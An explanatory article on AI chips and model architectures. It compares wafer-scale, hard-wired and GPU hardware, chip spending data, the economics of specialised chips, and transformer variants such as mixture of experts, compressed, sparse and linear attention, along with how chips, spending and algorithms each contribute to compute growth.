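Cerebras makes one chip from almost a whole silicon wafer. The third version covers about 46,000 square millimetres and has 44 GB of on-chip memory with a bandwidth of 21,000 terabytes per second. It can train models as well as run them, so it is narrow mainly in how it uses memory. In May 2025 Artificial Analysis measured a Cerebras system at 2,522 tokens per second for one user on Llama 4 Maverick, a mixture-of-experts model with 400 billion parameters. Nvidia reached 1,038 tokens per second with eight B200 GPUs.

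Cerebras was therefore 2.4 times as fast, but it needed far more silicon. At 8 bits per parameter, Maverick takes up 400 GB, which requires at least ten wafers. Their total area is about 36 times that of the eight GPUs. The wafers can serve many users at once, but the speed test doesn't measure how many, so we can't infer the relative cost per token from the area.

On-chip memory capacity will be hard to increase because memory cells have nearly stopped shrinking. Designers can spread a model over more chips, but that brings back the delays from communication between chips.

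Customers have been willing to pay for speed. In January 2026 OpenAI agreed to buy up to 750 megawatts of computing capacity from Cerebras, in a deal reportedly worth more than $10 billion. In December 2025 Nvidia licensed Groq's technology and hired its founder, at a reported cost of about $20 billion. In March 2026 Nvidia announced a rack of 256 Groq chips with about 500 MB of memory each. Together the chips hold 128 GB, less than half the HBM capacity of one TPU 8i.

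Nvidia designed the rack to work alongside its GPUs. The GPUs handle prefill and attention, and the Groq chips do much of the remaining work in decode. This avoids the capacity problem because the GPUs can keep the large KV caches in HBM. It also shows that Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from narrower chips, sees a use for them, though only as an addition to its GPUs, which still do most of the varied work.

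### A model wired into the silicon

Taalas, a Canadian company, makes even narrower chips. Its first product, announced in February 2026, permanently stores the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B in the chip's circuits. The chip doesn't have to fetch weights because each one is next to the circuit that multiplies by it.

Taalas reports about 17,000 tokens per second per user. A TPU 8i running the same model with 4-bit weights would have to read 4 GB per token, so its bandwidth would limit it to about 2,150 tokens per second. Taalas's figure is about eight times that, and its chip is made on an older 6 nm process.

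The chip has severe limits. It uses weights of 3 and 6 bits, and Taalas acknowledges that this makes the answers somewhat worse. It holds only 8 billion parameters, even though its area of about 815 square millimetres is near the largest that manufacturers can make in one piece. At the same density, Nvidia's 550-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Ultra would need 69 chips of this size. Users can adjust the chip's built-in model with small add-on sets of weights but can't replace it.

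Llama 3.1 was 19 months old when Taalas announced its chip. Taalas says it can turn a new model into a chip in about two months by changing only two of the chip's layers. Even so, a hard-wired chip makes sense only for a model that its owner will keep using for a year or more. That could include translation or speech models, where an older model may be good enough, but is much less likely to include frontier models, which developers replace every few months.

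### What buyers have chosen so far

The best public data on adoption come from Epoch AI, which estimates how much buyers spent on 24 types of AI chip each quarter and how much performance they got per dollar. It defines performance as peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. The table adds up Epoch's figures for the chips it lists separately.

| Quarter | Spending, billions of 2025 dollars | Nvidia's share of spending | Nvidia's share of performance |
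|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2024 | 22.4 | 80% | 70% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 38.5 | 81% | 65% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 60.1 | 80% | 73% |

Nvidia's share of spending barely changed in two years, while the market nearly tripled. Sales of TPUs and Trainium chips grew quickly, but so did Nvidia's. By this measure, the industry had not clearly moved to narrower chips before 2026, but the data leave out Groq, Cerebras, and the chips that Microsoft and Meta make for themselves. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* gives most of its estimates a range of about 1.5 times in either direction, and its Trainium estimates are the least certain.

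Performance per dollar rose about 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It hardly improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300. Narrower chips can't explain this growth, because the average rose more over the period for the Nvidia chips listed separately (2.8-fold) than for all chips (2.5-fold). At the end of 2025, including other companies' chips raised the average by only about 9%.

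Epoch AI's estimates of performance per dollar for individual chips favor Google's and Amazon's over Nvidia's, partly because they use different kinds of prices. Google and Amazon design their own chips, so Epoch AI uses what they pay their manufacturing partners. For Nvidia's chips, it uses the market price, which includes Nvidia's profit. On this basis, Google's TPU v6e, the generation before Ironwood, has 5.9 times the performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100. The figure is 4.4 times for Amazon's Trainium2 and 2.3 times for Nvidia's GB300, the version of the B300 sold with an Nvidia CPU.

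A rough correction for Nvidia's markup reverses the result. Epoch AI's *Methodology* estimates that a B200 costs about $6,400 to produce, while buyers of the closely related GB200 pay $33,000 to $42,000. At its production cost, the B200 would give about nine times the performance per dollar of an H100 at market price, which is better than the TPU v6e. This doesn't prove that Nvidia has the better design, because the TPU figure still includes the profit of Google's partner Broadcom and the B200 is a newer chip. But it does show that most of the TPU's apparent lead comes from Nvidia's markup rather than chip architecture.

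That saving still matters to a company as large as Google. Epoch AI found that Google held more AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 than Microsoft, Meta or Amazon, mostly because of its TPUs. But until recently, almost no other company could buy TPUs.

By November 2025, Anthropic had committed to more than a million of Google's TPUs, planning to buy about 400,000 and rent the rest, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Google now has nearly 100 TPU customers, and Tom's Hardware reports that Meta has become one of them. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that sales of TPU systems were "a meaningful contributor". Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects TPU revenue to grow in 2027, according to *Amazon Reports $25 Billion Chip Pace*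 (EconoTimes, 2026).

Amazon's chip business has also grown, passing a run rate of $25 billion a year in mid-2026 and more than doubling annually, according to Chen (2026) in *AWS chip business passes US$25 billion run rate*. Trainium accounts for only part of this figure, which covers all of Amazon's own chips, including its Graviton CPUs. By comparison, buyers were spending about $190 billion a year on Nvidia's AI chips at the end of 2025. Amazon plans to offer Trainium outside its own data centres in late 2027, and customers' commitments to buy Trainium and Graviton capacity rose more than 20-fold in a year, as 鲍 (2026) reports in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*.

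These contracts suggest that Nvidia's share will fall. *Nvidia Fiscal Q2* (Kindig, 2026) cites forecasts that Nvidia's share of the accelerator market will drop from about 90% to about 70% by the end of 2026. The 90% figure is higher than the share in Epoch AI's data, so the forecasts must define the market differently. Complete sales figures for 2026 aren't available yet. A fall to 70% would be a real shift, but most of the spending would go to GPUs.

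### When a narrower chip pays

A specialised chip has to earn back the cost of designing it before general chips catch up. Thompson and Spanuth turned this into a formula. Specialising pays if:

s ≥ ((1 + λ)^T − 1) / (T × ln(1 + λ))

s is the speedup over a general chip, and λ is how much general chips improve each year. T is how many years of general chips a buyer could get for the price of one specialised chip. The right-hand side is the average speed of those general chips over T years, compared with the first one. T depends on costs:

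T = (m / 2) × (1 + F / (κ × N))

m is how long a buyer keeps a general chip, F is the cost of designing the specialised chip, κ is the cost of making one chip of either kind, and N is the number of specialised chips produced. Thompson and Spanuth set m at 4 years, F at $30 million and κ at $50, which are figures for ordinary processors around 2018.

Suppose a specialised chip is 10 times as fast as a general one and its designer makes 167,000 of them. The design then costs $180 per chip, or 3.6 times the manufacturing cost, so T is 2 × 4.6 = 9.2 years. If general chips improve 48% a year, as they did from 2000 to 2004, they average about 10 times their starting speed over 9.2 years, so the specialised chip just breaks even. The table gives the break-even volume for other cases.

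| Speedup | General chips improve 48% a year | General chips improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100× | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 10× | 167,000 chips | 27,000 chips |
| 2× | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

Improvement in general-purpose chips fell to 8% a year between 2008 and 2013, according to US government price statistics. This slowdown gave users an economic reason to switch to specialised chips. Thompson and Spanuth warned that the shift could reinforce itself, because each user who leaves general-purpose chips takes away money that would have funded their improvement.

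The formula is too favorable to narrower chips in the last column, because T is 46 years with 27,000 chips and no one keeps a chip that long. If buyers replaced both kinds of chip every four years, and the designer paid for a new design each time, a tenfold speedup would need about 32,000 chips and a twofold one about 200,000. Volume still matters a great deal under this simpler rule, but the rate of improvement matters less.

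New AI chips compete mainly with GPUs rather than CPUs, and Thompson and Spanuth already class GPUs as specialised. Performance per dollar in AI chips has been rising 49% a year, almost exactly as fast as it rose for general processors in their best years. Specialised chips usually failed when CPUs were improving that quickly, and a company with a narrower chip now faces the same pace of improvement in GPUs. The slowdown of Moore's law therefore explains the move from CPUs to GPUs much better than it explains a move from GPUs to narrower chips.

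Nvidia's profit margin helps to explain the second move. Suppose a company spends $1 billion developing a chip that is no faster than a B200 and costs the same $6,400 to make. This assumed development cost is well above the $80 million that Thompson and Spanuth gave for a leading-edge design in 2018, to allow for higher costs and for software. Compared with paying Nvidia about $37,000 per chip, the company saves about $30,000 on each one and recovers its investment after about 33,000 chips. Anthropic's order alone is 30 times that. Large buyers can therefore gain from making their own chips even if those chips are no faster, though Nvidia could reduce that gain by cutting its prices.

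The formula also leaves out the cost of rewriting software, which Thompson and Spanuth estimate at $11 per line, or about $1 million for a program of 100,000 lines. This cost discourages buyers from switching to specialised chips, and from switching back once they have.

### The hardware lottery

In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), the computer scientist Sara Hooker argued that research ideas often succeed because they suit the hardware and software available at the time, not because they are better than the alternatives. Narrower chips would make this worse, because a better architecture might run so slowly on chips built for today's architectures that researchers would give up on it.

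Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Researchers had the basic training method by the 1980s, but CPUs were too slow for large networks, and interest faded. In 2012 the image-recognition network AlexNet, trained on GPUs, made errors on 16.4% of the images in a well-known contest, compared with 25.8% for the best program of the year before. GPUs were designed for graphics and happened to suit neural networks. Hooker worries that other good ideas may need hardware that no one has a reason to build.

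There is some direct evidence that existing chips and software can put unusual designs at a disadvantage. In 2019 two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported that capsule networks, an alternative design for image recognition, ran poorly on GPUs and TPUs because their main operation didn't fit the software's optimised routines. That doesn't show that capsule networks would have outperformed other designs on better hardware. The argument is hard to test because an idea that researchers abandoned early leaves little evidence of how good it could have been.

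Most AI chips are specialized for matrix multiplication rather than for a particular model architecture. The first TPU, for example, came before the transformer and suited it well. But this is limited evidence that current chips will suit future architectures, because researchers were already choosing among designs that ran well on GPUs and TPUs. An architecture that used little matrix multiplication would be at a disadvantage on every chip in the table at the start of this section except the CPU.

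Another reply is that chip design is getting faster, so hardware can be adapted to new ideas sooner. The researchers at Patterson and Dean's dinner expected AI to make specialised chips much cheaper to design. If that happens, F in the break-even formula falls, and smaller markets could justify their own chips. But a new model architecture would benefit only after someone had shown that it was worth designing a chip for, which usually requires training a large model on existing hardware.

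The risk depends on how narrow the chip is. If developers stopped using mixture-of-experts models, Google's TPU 8i would benefit less from its network but could still run other models. A Groq chip would be less useful if new models needed much more memory. A Taalas chip runs only one model, so it is useful only as long as that model is. Researchers can still try unusual designs on GPUs, which are still most of what companies buy, but those designs have to compete with transformers that engineers have spent years tuning for the same chips.

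## Changing the model instead of the chip

A new model architecture can reduce the arithmetic a chip does for each token or the data it reads from memory. The largest measured gain came when transformers replaced LSTMs. Most later architectures are modified transformers, and many are designed to use less memory rather than less arithmetic.

### Why transformers replaced recurrent networks

An LSTM reads text one token at a time and summarizes what it has read in a fixed-size set of numbers called its state. Each update needs the state from the previous token, so a 1,000-token passage takes 1,000 sequential steps. A chip can process many passages at once, but it can't process the tokens within a passage in parallel.

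A transformer avoids this chain. In each layer, it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. Attention then compares a token's query with its own key and the key of every earlier token:

weight of token i = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the query, kᵢ is the key of token i, and d is the length of each list. The result is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. If two tokens score 2 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12, so the result comes mostly from the first token's value.

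During training, the whole passage is available from the start, so the chip can compute every token's query, key and value together by multiplying large matrices, the operation GPUs and TPUs do best. The number of sequential steps depends on the number of layers, not the length of the text.

The transformer's drawback is that long texts take much more computation and memory. A passage ten times as long needs about 100 times as many comparisons between tokens. A transformer also has to keep the keys and values of all earlier tokens in its KV cache, while an LSTM's state stays the same size.

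### Measuring the gain

A team led by Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tried to find out which changes were responsible. They measured each change by how much more computation the older method needs to reach the same loss.

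The first experiments were ablations, each replacing one part of a modern transformer with an older version. The model had only 3.6 million parameters.

| Newer part | Older part | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling the numbers before each step in a layer | Rescaling them afterwards | 1.87× |
| AdamW, a method of updating the weights | Plain gradient descent | 1.67× |
| Rotary encoding of word order | Sinusoidal encoding | 1.44× |
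| SwiGLU, a function applied inside each layer | GeLU | 1.17× |
| Newer schedules for the size of updates | Older schedules | under 1.05× |

These gains don't simply multiply. Reverting four parts at once reduced efficiency by a factor of only 1.33, not the factor of 3.55 expected from the separate results. At this small scale, the modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM. Adding published estimates for mixture of experts, better data and better tokenizers raised the total efficiency gain to a factor of about 76, far below 22,000.

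The second set of experiments trained networks of different sizes and fitted a curve to each design:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

C is the training computation in FLOP, and 1.9 is the estimated loss that no model could avoid. For the LSTM, A is 39.7 and α is 0.067. For a transformer with early-style parts, A is 74.9 and α is 0.089. The transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows because its exponent, α, is larger.

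Setting the two losses equal gives the computation an LSTM would need to match the transformer. The ratio of the LSTM's computation to the transformer's grows as C^0.33, so it roughly doubles with every tenfold increase in training computation. With these rounded constants, the transformer is about 6 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP, 29 times at 10¹⁷ and 1,400 times at 1.3 × 10²², the amount the researchers use for 2023.

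Gundlach and colleagues estimate that two changes together produced a 1,309-fold gain. They attribute a factor of 352 to the transformer and 3.7 to Chinchilla, a 2022 training recipe that uses smaller models and more text for the same budget. Their abstract for the ICML 2026 conference accounts for a total gain of 6,930-fold, but a later version of the paper lowers that to 3,360-fold. The lower total leaves a factor of 6.5 unexplained in the original estimate of about 22,000-fold, though it still accounts for about 80% of that estimate on a logarithmic scale.

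### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters and trained on 40 tokens per parameter, which took about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP by the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token. The 2023 figure extends the curves to about 65,000 times that much compute. If the difference between the two exponents were up to 25% smaller or larger, the total gain would range from 485-fold to 35,860-fold, even with the curves fixed to the measured results at 10¹⁶ FLOP.

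The LSTM may also have been at a disadvantage because researchers spent years learning how to scale transformers, and few have tried to do the same for LSTMs. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that better settings could narrow the gap.

The study may also leave out some gains. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* points out that the study gives mixture of experts a fixed gain of 2, while one paper estimates a gain of 7 at 10²² FLOP, another estimates 20 at 10²⁰, and both find that the gain grows with computation. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objects that the study omits the changes that made long inputs practical. The experiments couldn't have measured those changes, because the models processed only 128 tokens at a time. Counting FLOP also leaves out the transformer's other advantage, that parallel chips can do its arithmetic faster.

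The exact total is therefore very uncertain, but there is better evidence that the transformer's advantage grows with scale. This makes the gains from model architecture hard to separate from the gains from hardware. According to Forethought, the researchers' earlier figures imply a 21,400-fold gain from 2017 to 2025 at the compute budgets developers actually had, but only a 155-fold gain if budgets had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Without better chips and higher spending, switching to transformers would have helped much less.

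### Mixture of experts

In an ordinary transformer, each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately and usually holds most of the parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. A small router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run.

The arithmetic per token then depends on the active parameters, while the memory depends on all of them:

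arithmetic ≈ 2 × active parameters

storage = total parameters × bytes per parameter

*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) describes a model with 229.9 billion parameters, of which 9.8 billion are active for each token. Each layer has 256 experts and uses eight of them per token. The model needs about 20 billion FLOP per token, while a dense model of the same size would need about 460 billion. At 4.5 bits per weight, it takes up 129 GB, while a dense model that does the same amount of computation per token would take up less than 6 GB.

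Using more but smaller experts seems to work better. MiniMax, the Chinese company that made M2, compared 32 experts, two of them active, with 128 smaller ones, eight of them active. Both setups had the same number of total and active parameters. With the smaller experts, the score rose from 19.6 to 24.1 on a mathematics test and from 29.7 to 32.5 on a coding test. One likely reason is that there are more than a trillion ways to choose eight experts from 128, but only 496 ways to choose two from 32.

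Mixture of experts saves a lot of arithmetic but makes the chip depend more on its memory, especially when it serves many users, because their tokens need different experts. If the router chose at random, 100 tokens would use about 96% of M2's experts, but each expert would process only about three tokens, so the chip would read nearly all the weights and do little arithmetic with each. Ignoring the KV cache, a model that sends each token to 1/32 of its experts would need about 9,400 users to keep a TPU 8i's multipliers busy, compared with 294 for the dense model in the earlier example.

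### Storing less for each token

Attention normally runs several times in parallel in each layer, in units called heads. With a separate key and value for every head, the cache becomes very large. Its size per token is:

bytes = 2 × layers × key-value heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 is for the key and the value. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key and one value. M2 has 48 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, so its cache is a sixth of the size it would be if each query head had its own key and value.

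Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, instead compresses all of a token's keys and values in a layer into one short list, as *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) explains. The size per token becomes:

bytes = layers × length of the compressed list × bytes per number

The chip has to do extra multiplications to use the compressed list, but this is usually worthwhile in decode, where the multipliers are mostly idle. Kimi K3, a 2.8-trillion-parameter model released in July 2026, uses a version of this method in a quarter of its layers.

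DeepSeek has since gone further by compressing across tokens. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) alternates two kinds of layer. One merges every few tokens into a single cache entry and reads only the most relevant entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry but reads all of them. Both also keep the most recent tokens uncompressed. With a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 10% as much cache as its predecessor, V3.2, and about 2% as much as a common grouped-query design.

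*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) shrinks the cache further by sharing entries between layers and using 4-bit numbers. The part of the cache that grows with the text takes up 890 bytes per token, a 437-fold reduction from the roughly 389,000 bytes in DeepSeek's first language model, from 2023. Shorter numbers explain roughly a factor of four, and the rest comes mainly from the model's design. Over about the same three years, the bandwidth of a stack of high-bandwidth memory rose only 1.6-fold.

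V4.1-Flash also reduces the computation needed for prefill. Its upper 20 layers take their long-range keys and values from the output of layer 20, so most input tokens can skip those layers. The model uses 8 billion parameters per token in prefill and 16 billion in decode. DeepSeek says storage and data movement have become more prominent bottlenecks because earlier designs already cut the arithmetic.

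### Reading fewer tokens

Sparse attention keeps all the keys and values but reads only some of them. The simplest version is a sliding window, in which a layer reads only the most recent tokens. Newer versions select which tokens to read.

*MiniMax Sparse Attention* (Lai, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the version of sparse attention in MiniMax's M3 model. It divides the text into blocks of 128 tokens. A small extra set of queries and keys, called the index, scores every earlier token, and each block receives the score of its highest-scoring token. The model uses these scores to choose 16 blocks, always including the current one, and applies ordinary attention to the tokens in them, at most 2,048.

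For a text of N tokens, full attention and this method need the following numbers of FLOP:

full = 2 × H × d × N²

sparse = G × d × N² + 4 × H × d × N × 2,048

H is the number of query heads, G is the number of key-value heads, and d is the number of values per head, assumed to be the same in the index. With 64 query heads, four key-value heads and a text of 1,048,576 tokens, the formulas give a 28.4-fold saving, which matches the reported figure.

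The index still compares every token with every earlier one, so computation still grows quadratically with the length of the text. In this example, the index accounts for 89% of the remaining arithmetic, and the total reduction in arithmetic could never exceed 32-fold, however long the text. Measured speedups on an Nvidia H800 GPU were 14.2-fold for prefill and 7.6-fold for decode. A test model with 109 billion parameters, trained on 3 trillion tokens, performed about as well as one with full attention.

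The method works on blocks of tokens because GPUs handle scattered single tokens poorly. The software loads each block once and uses it for every query that selected it. The chip reads much less data per token this way but still has to store the whole cache.

### Layers with a fixed-size memory

Linear attention replaces the growing cache with a fixed-size table of numbers, much as an LSTM does. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a recent version called Kimi Delta Attention. For each new token, the layer first shrinks the old contents of the table slightly, with a separate rate for each row. It then updates the table S:

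S ← S + β × k × (v − Sᵀk)ᵀ

Sᵀk is the value the table currently returns for the key k, v is the new value, and β sets the strength of the correction. If the table returns 5 for a key of length one and the new value is 8, a full-strength update adds the missing 3. In tests with models of 5 to 15 billion parameters, this version scored about 2 to 6 percentage points higher in mathematics than an earlier version with a single rate per head.

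The work per token grows with d² and not with the length of the text, so reading N tokens takes arithmetic proportional to N × d² instead of N² × d. Training can still run in parallel because the update is linear in S, which lets software combine the updates for a block of tokens into matrix multiplications. Software can't combine an LSTM's updates this way because an LSTM passes its state through nonlinear functions at every step.

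State-space models, such as Mamba, also keep a state of fixed size, but their update rules come from the mathematics of systems that change over time. Nvidia's Nemotron 3 models, including the one with 550 billion parameters, combine Mamba layers with attention.

A fixed-size table with 128 rows can store at most 128 unrelated keys without mixing them up, because only that many directions can be perpendicular to one another. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) finds that linear layers handle knowledge and very short contexts well, but that recalling details from more than a few hundred tokens back requires attention. Linear layers learn such recall so slowly that much longer training is unlikely to make them match attention.

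Developers therefore mix linear and attention layers, commonly using three linear layers for each attention layer. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 250-billion-parameter model of this kind that handles a million tokens with about a quarter of the memory and computation of an all-attention design.

### A million tokens under two designs

M2's published dimensions allow a direct comparison, although the model supports only 192,000 tokens. It has 62 layers and eight key-value heads. Assuming 128 numbers per head and 16 bits per number, both common choices, each layer stores 2 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 4,096 bytes per token.

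The hybrid keeps attention in 16 of its 62 layers. Each of the other 46 has 48 tables of 128 × 128 numbers, which together take up about 1.6 MB however long the text is.

| Design | Growth per token | Fixed part | Total at 1 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention with 48 separate keys and values | 1,524 KB | none | 1,524 GB |
| Grouped attention in all 62 layers | 254 KB | none | 254 GB |
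| Hybrid, grouped attention in 16 layers | 66 KB | 0.07 GB | 66 GB |

On a TPU 8i, the 254 GB cache would leave only 34 GB for the model's weights. The chip could read that cache about 34 times a second, which limits a single user to about 34 tokens per second before counting the time needed to read the weights. The hybrid raises this limit to about 131 tokens per second. For texts shorter than 384 tokens, the hybrid would need more memory, because its fixed tables would be larger than the keys and values they replace.

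The hybrid's cache still grows with the text, but only about a quarter as fast. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about 0.9 GB of cache for a million tokens, not counting its small sliding-window cache. Compressing and sharing cache entries can therefore save more memory than replacing three quarters of the attention layers.

### What open-weight models use

*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (Tan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) lists the designs of eleven high-performing models whose weights were public in September 2026.

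| Model | Total parameters (billions) | Active per token (billions) | How its layers relate tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 2,800 | 104 | 3 linear layers to 1 with latent attention |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B | 2,400 | 95 | 3 linear to 1 with full grouped attention |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 1,600 | 49 | Compressed attention, partly sparse |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | 1,020 | 42 | 60 sliding-window layers, 10 with full grouped attention |
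| GLM-5.3 | 744 | 40 | Sparse latent attention |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 552 | 16 | Compressed sparse attention with sliding windows |
| MiniMax-M3 | 428 | 23 | 57 sparse layers, 3 with full attention |
| K2-Horizon | 375 | 23 | Full grouped attention |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 320 | 18 | 34 linear layers, 11 sparse |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 176 | 6 | 3 linear to 1 sparse |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | not listed separately | 3 linear to 1 with full grouped attention |

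Ten of the eleven models use only about 3% to 6% of their parameters to generate each token. The models' attention designs vary much more. Five have linear attention layers, while K2-Horizon still uses full attention throughout. All eleven keep some way to look up individual earlier tokens.

Models that combine different attention or memory mechanisms have become more common. Among the models that Tan and colleagues could classify, none of the six from 2022 and 2023 did this, but 36% of those from 2024 and 2025 did, as did 63% of those from 2026. The researchers chose the models by hand, so these shares don't measure the whole market. They also count models that mix full and sliding-window attention, as well as those that use linear layers.

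MiniMax, by contrast, returned to full attention for a time with M2 in October 2025, after mixing linear and full attention in its earlier model, MiniMax-Text-01. MiniMax (2025) wrote at the time that efficient attention "still has some way to go" before it could definitively beat full attention.

The earlier hybrid had matched full attention on standard tests, but at larger scale it showed weaknesses on problems that required several steps of reasoning. MiniMax developed smaller tests to detect these weaknesses but didn't trust them to predict how a larger model would perform. The software was also less mature. Linear layers were sensitive to low-precision storage, and it was harder to reuse work on a shared input or apply speculative decoding.

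For M2, the company also tried mixing full attention with sliding windows, and trained some versions on trillions of tokens.

| Test | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 60.3 | 60.3 |
| Finding common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| Finding common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| Translation using material in the input | 60.0 | 45.0 |

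The usual short tests showed no loss, so developers who rely on them could easily miss the problem. The table is evidence only against sliding windows, because MiniMax reports linear attention's weaknesses without figures. By June 2026, the company had moved to sparse attention in M3, which saves computation but keeps every token available. Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model have since used linear layers at more than ten times M2's size, so MiniMax's decision seems to reflect the methods and software of 2025 more than a lasting objection.

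### Writing many tokens at once

Diffusion language models change the order in which a model generates text. The model starts with a block of blank positions, predicts all of them at once, keeps the highest-confidence predictions and repeats until the block is full. Most are still transformers, but each position in a block can draw on later positions as well as earlier ones.

If a block has B tokens and takes S passes, a model with N active parameters needs:

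arithmetic ≈ 2 × N × B × S

readings of the weights = S

A model that writes one token at a time needs 2 × N × B FLOP to write B tokens, and it reads its weights B times. A diffusion model that writes 32 tokens in eight passes therefore does eight times as much arithmetic but reads its weights a quarter as many times. For the 70-billion-parameter model on a TPU 8i in the earlier example, the limit for a single user would rise from 246 tokens per second to about 984.

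The advantage shrinks as more users share the chip, because the spare multipliers run out. In this example it disappears at about 37 users, ignoring the KV cache. Diffusion is therefore most attractive for a single user who wants fast answers, including on a phone or laptop. Quality can drop if the model fills in too many tokens per pass, because it predicts them independently of one another.

In May 2025, Google reported that its experimental model Gemini Diffusion generated 1,479 tokens per second. Later that year, the Chinese company Ant Group converted an existing language model into a diffusion model with 100 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues cover only models that generate one token at a time, so their list excludes diffusion models regardless of how well they perform.

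### New architectures or modified transformers

Much less is known about closed models. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes a 2025 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about "the basic Transformer architecture that all of today's models use". The remark is at least a year old and leaves room for large modifications. Google has described earlier Gemini models as mixtures of experts, but the leading closed laboratories don't publish enough to show whether their newest models use linear layers, how large their KV caches are or how many parameters they use per token. The best closed models are ahead of the open ones, so the open designs may not be the best available.

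The open models are best described as modified transformers. Mixture of experts changes the feed-forward network, and grouped, latent and sparse attention change how the model stores or reads earlier tokens. The hybrids change the most, with Kimi K3 and the largest Qwen model replacing ordinary attention in three quarters of their layers. Even these keep the transformer's stack of layers and depend on attention to recall earlier tokens exactly.

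They also still consist mostly of matrix multiplication, so they run on the same GPUs and TPUs. That makes them easy to adopt, but it may reflect the hardware lottery. A frontier model with no attention layers would be a clearer break. The results in *Physics of Language Models* suggest that building one would first require linear layers that can reliably recall details from much earlier in a text.

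## How much chips, spending and algorithms each contribute

Higher spending has contributed more than better chips to the growth of computing for language models. The computation used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and more than three quarters of that growth came from spending. Better algorithms may have mattered as much as the extra computation, but estimates of their effect vary widely.

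### Effective compute

Effective compute is computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, which measures how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of performance. If better methods halve the computation a model needs, the same chips provide twice the effective compute. Growth has three factors:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × growth in algorithmic efficiency

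Price-performance is peak computing performance per dollar spent on chips. Suppose that in one year a laboratory doubles its spending, price-performance rises 49%, as Epoch AI estimates, and algorithmic efficiency triples. Effective compute then grows 2 × 1.49 × 3, or about ninefold. Without better chips, it would grow sixfold.

The inputs are uncertain, so the table shows results for a range of published estimates. The last column gives the share of growth due to chips, measured on a logarithmic scale.

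| Case | Spending | Price-performance | Algorithms | Effective compute | Without better chips | Chips' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative year | 2× | 1.49× | 3× | 8.9× | 6× | 18% |
| Recent growth in training budgets | 3.5× | 1.49× | 3× | 16× | 10.5× | 15% |
| Low estimates | 1.7× | 1.36× | 1.3× | 3.0× | 2.2× | 28% |
| High estimates | 4× | 1.66× | 4× | 27× | 16× | 15% |
| No growth in spending | 1× | 1.49× | 3× | 4.5× | 3× | 27% |

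The low figure for spending is the growth of capital spending at the largest cloud companies, and the high figure is the growth of Anthropic's computing bill. The price-performance range is Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval. The low figure for algorithms comes from *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* and excludes gains from better training data. The high figure is a 2025 guess by Anthropic's Dario Amodei, which seems to include some hardware gains.

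If price-performance would otherwise grow 49% a year, a year without better chips reduces the computation a laboratory can buy with a given budget by a third. The loss compounds, so after five such years the laboratory would need 7.3 times as much money to buy the computation it could have bought with better chips.

Even 49% a year may be too high for the long run. Epoch AI puts the performance per dollar of Nvidia's GB300 at about 3.7 times that of the A100, which came out five years earlier. This works out to growth of about 30% a year.

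### Why the factors overlap

A change in one of the three factors often affects the others, although the formula treats them as separate. The transformer's advantage over older designs grows with the size of the training run, so some apparent progress in algorithms depends on having more computation. Forethought interprets the evidence as showing that algorithmic efficiency doubled about every 7 months (about 3.3-fold a year) at the compute budgets developers actually had, but would have doubled only every 13 months (about 1.9-fold a year) at a fixed budget of 10¹⁸ FLOP. Even the slower rate comes almost entirely from the switch to transformers.

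Some gains are also easy to count twice. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives the example of a new chip that supports number formats with fewer bits. Engineers adapt their training method to use these formats, which cuts the cost of the same work by a factor of 1.3. The chip's specifications already include that gain, so counting it again as an algorithmic improvement would inflate it to a factor of 1.69.

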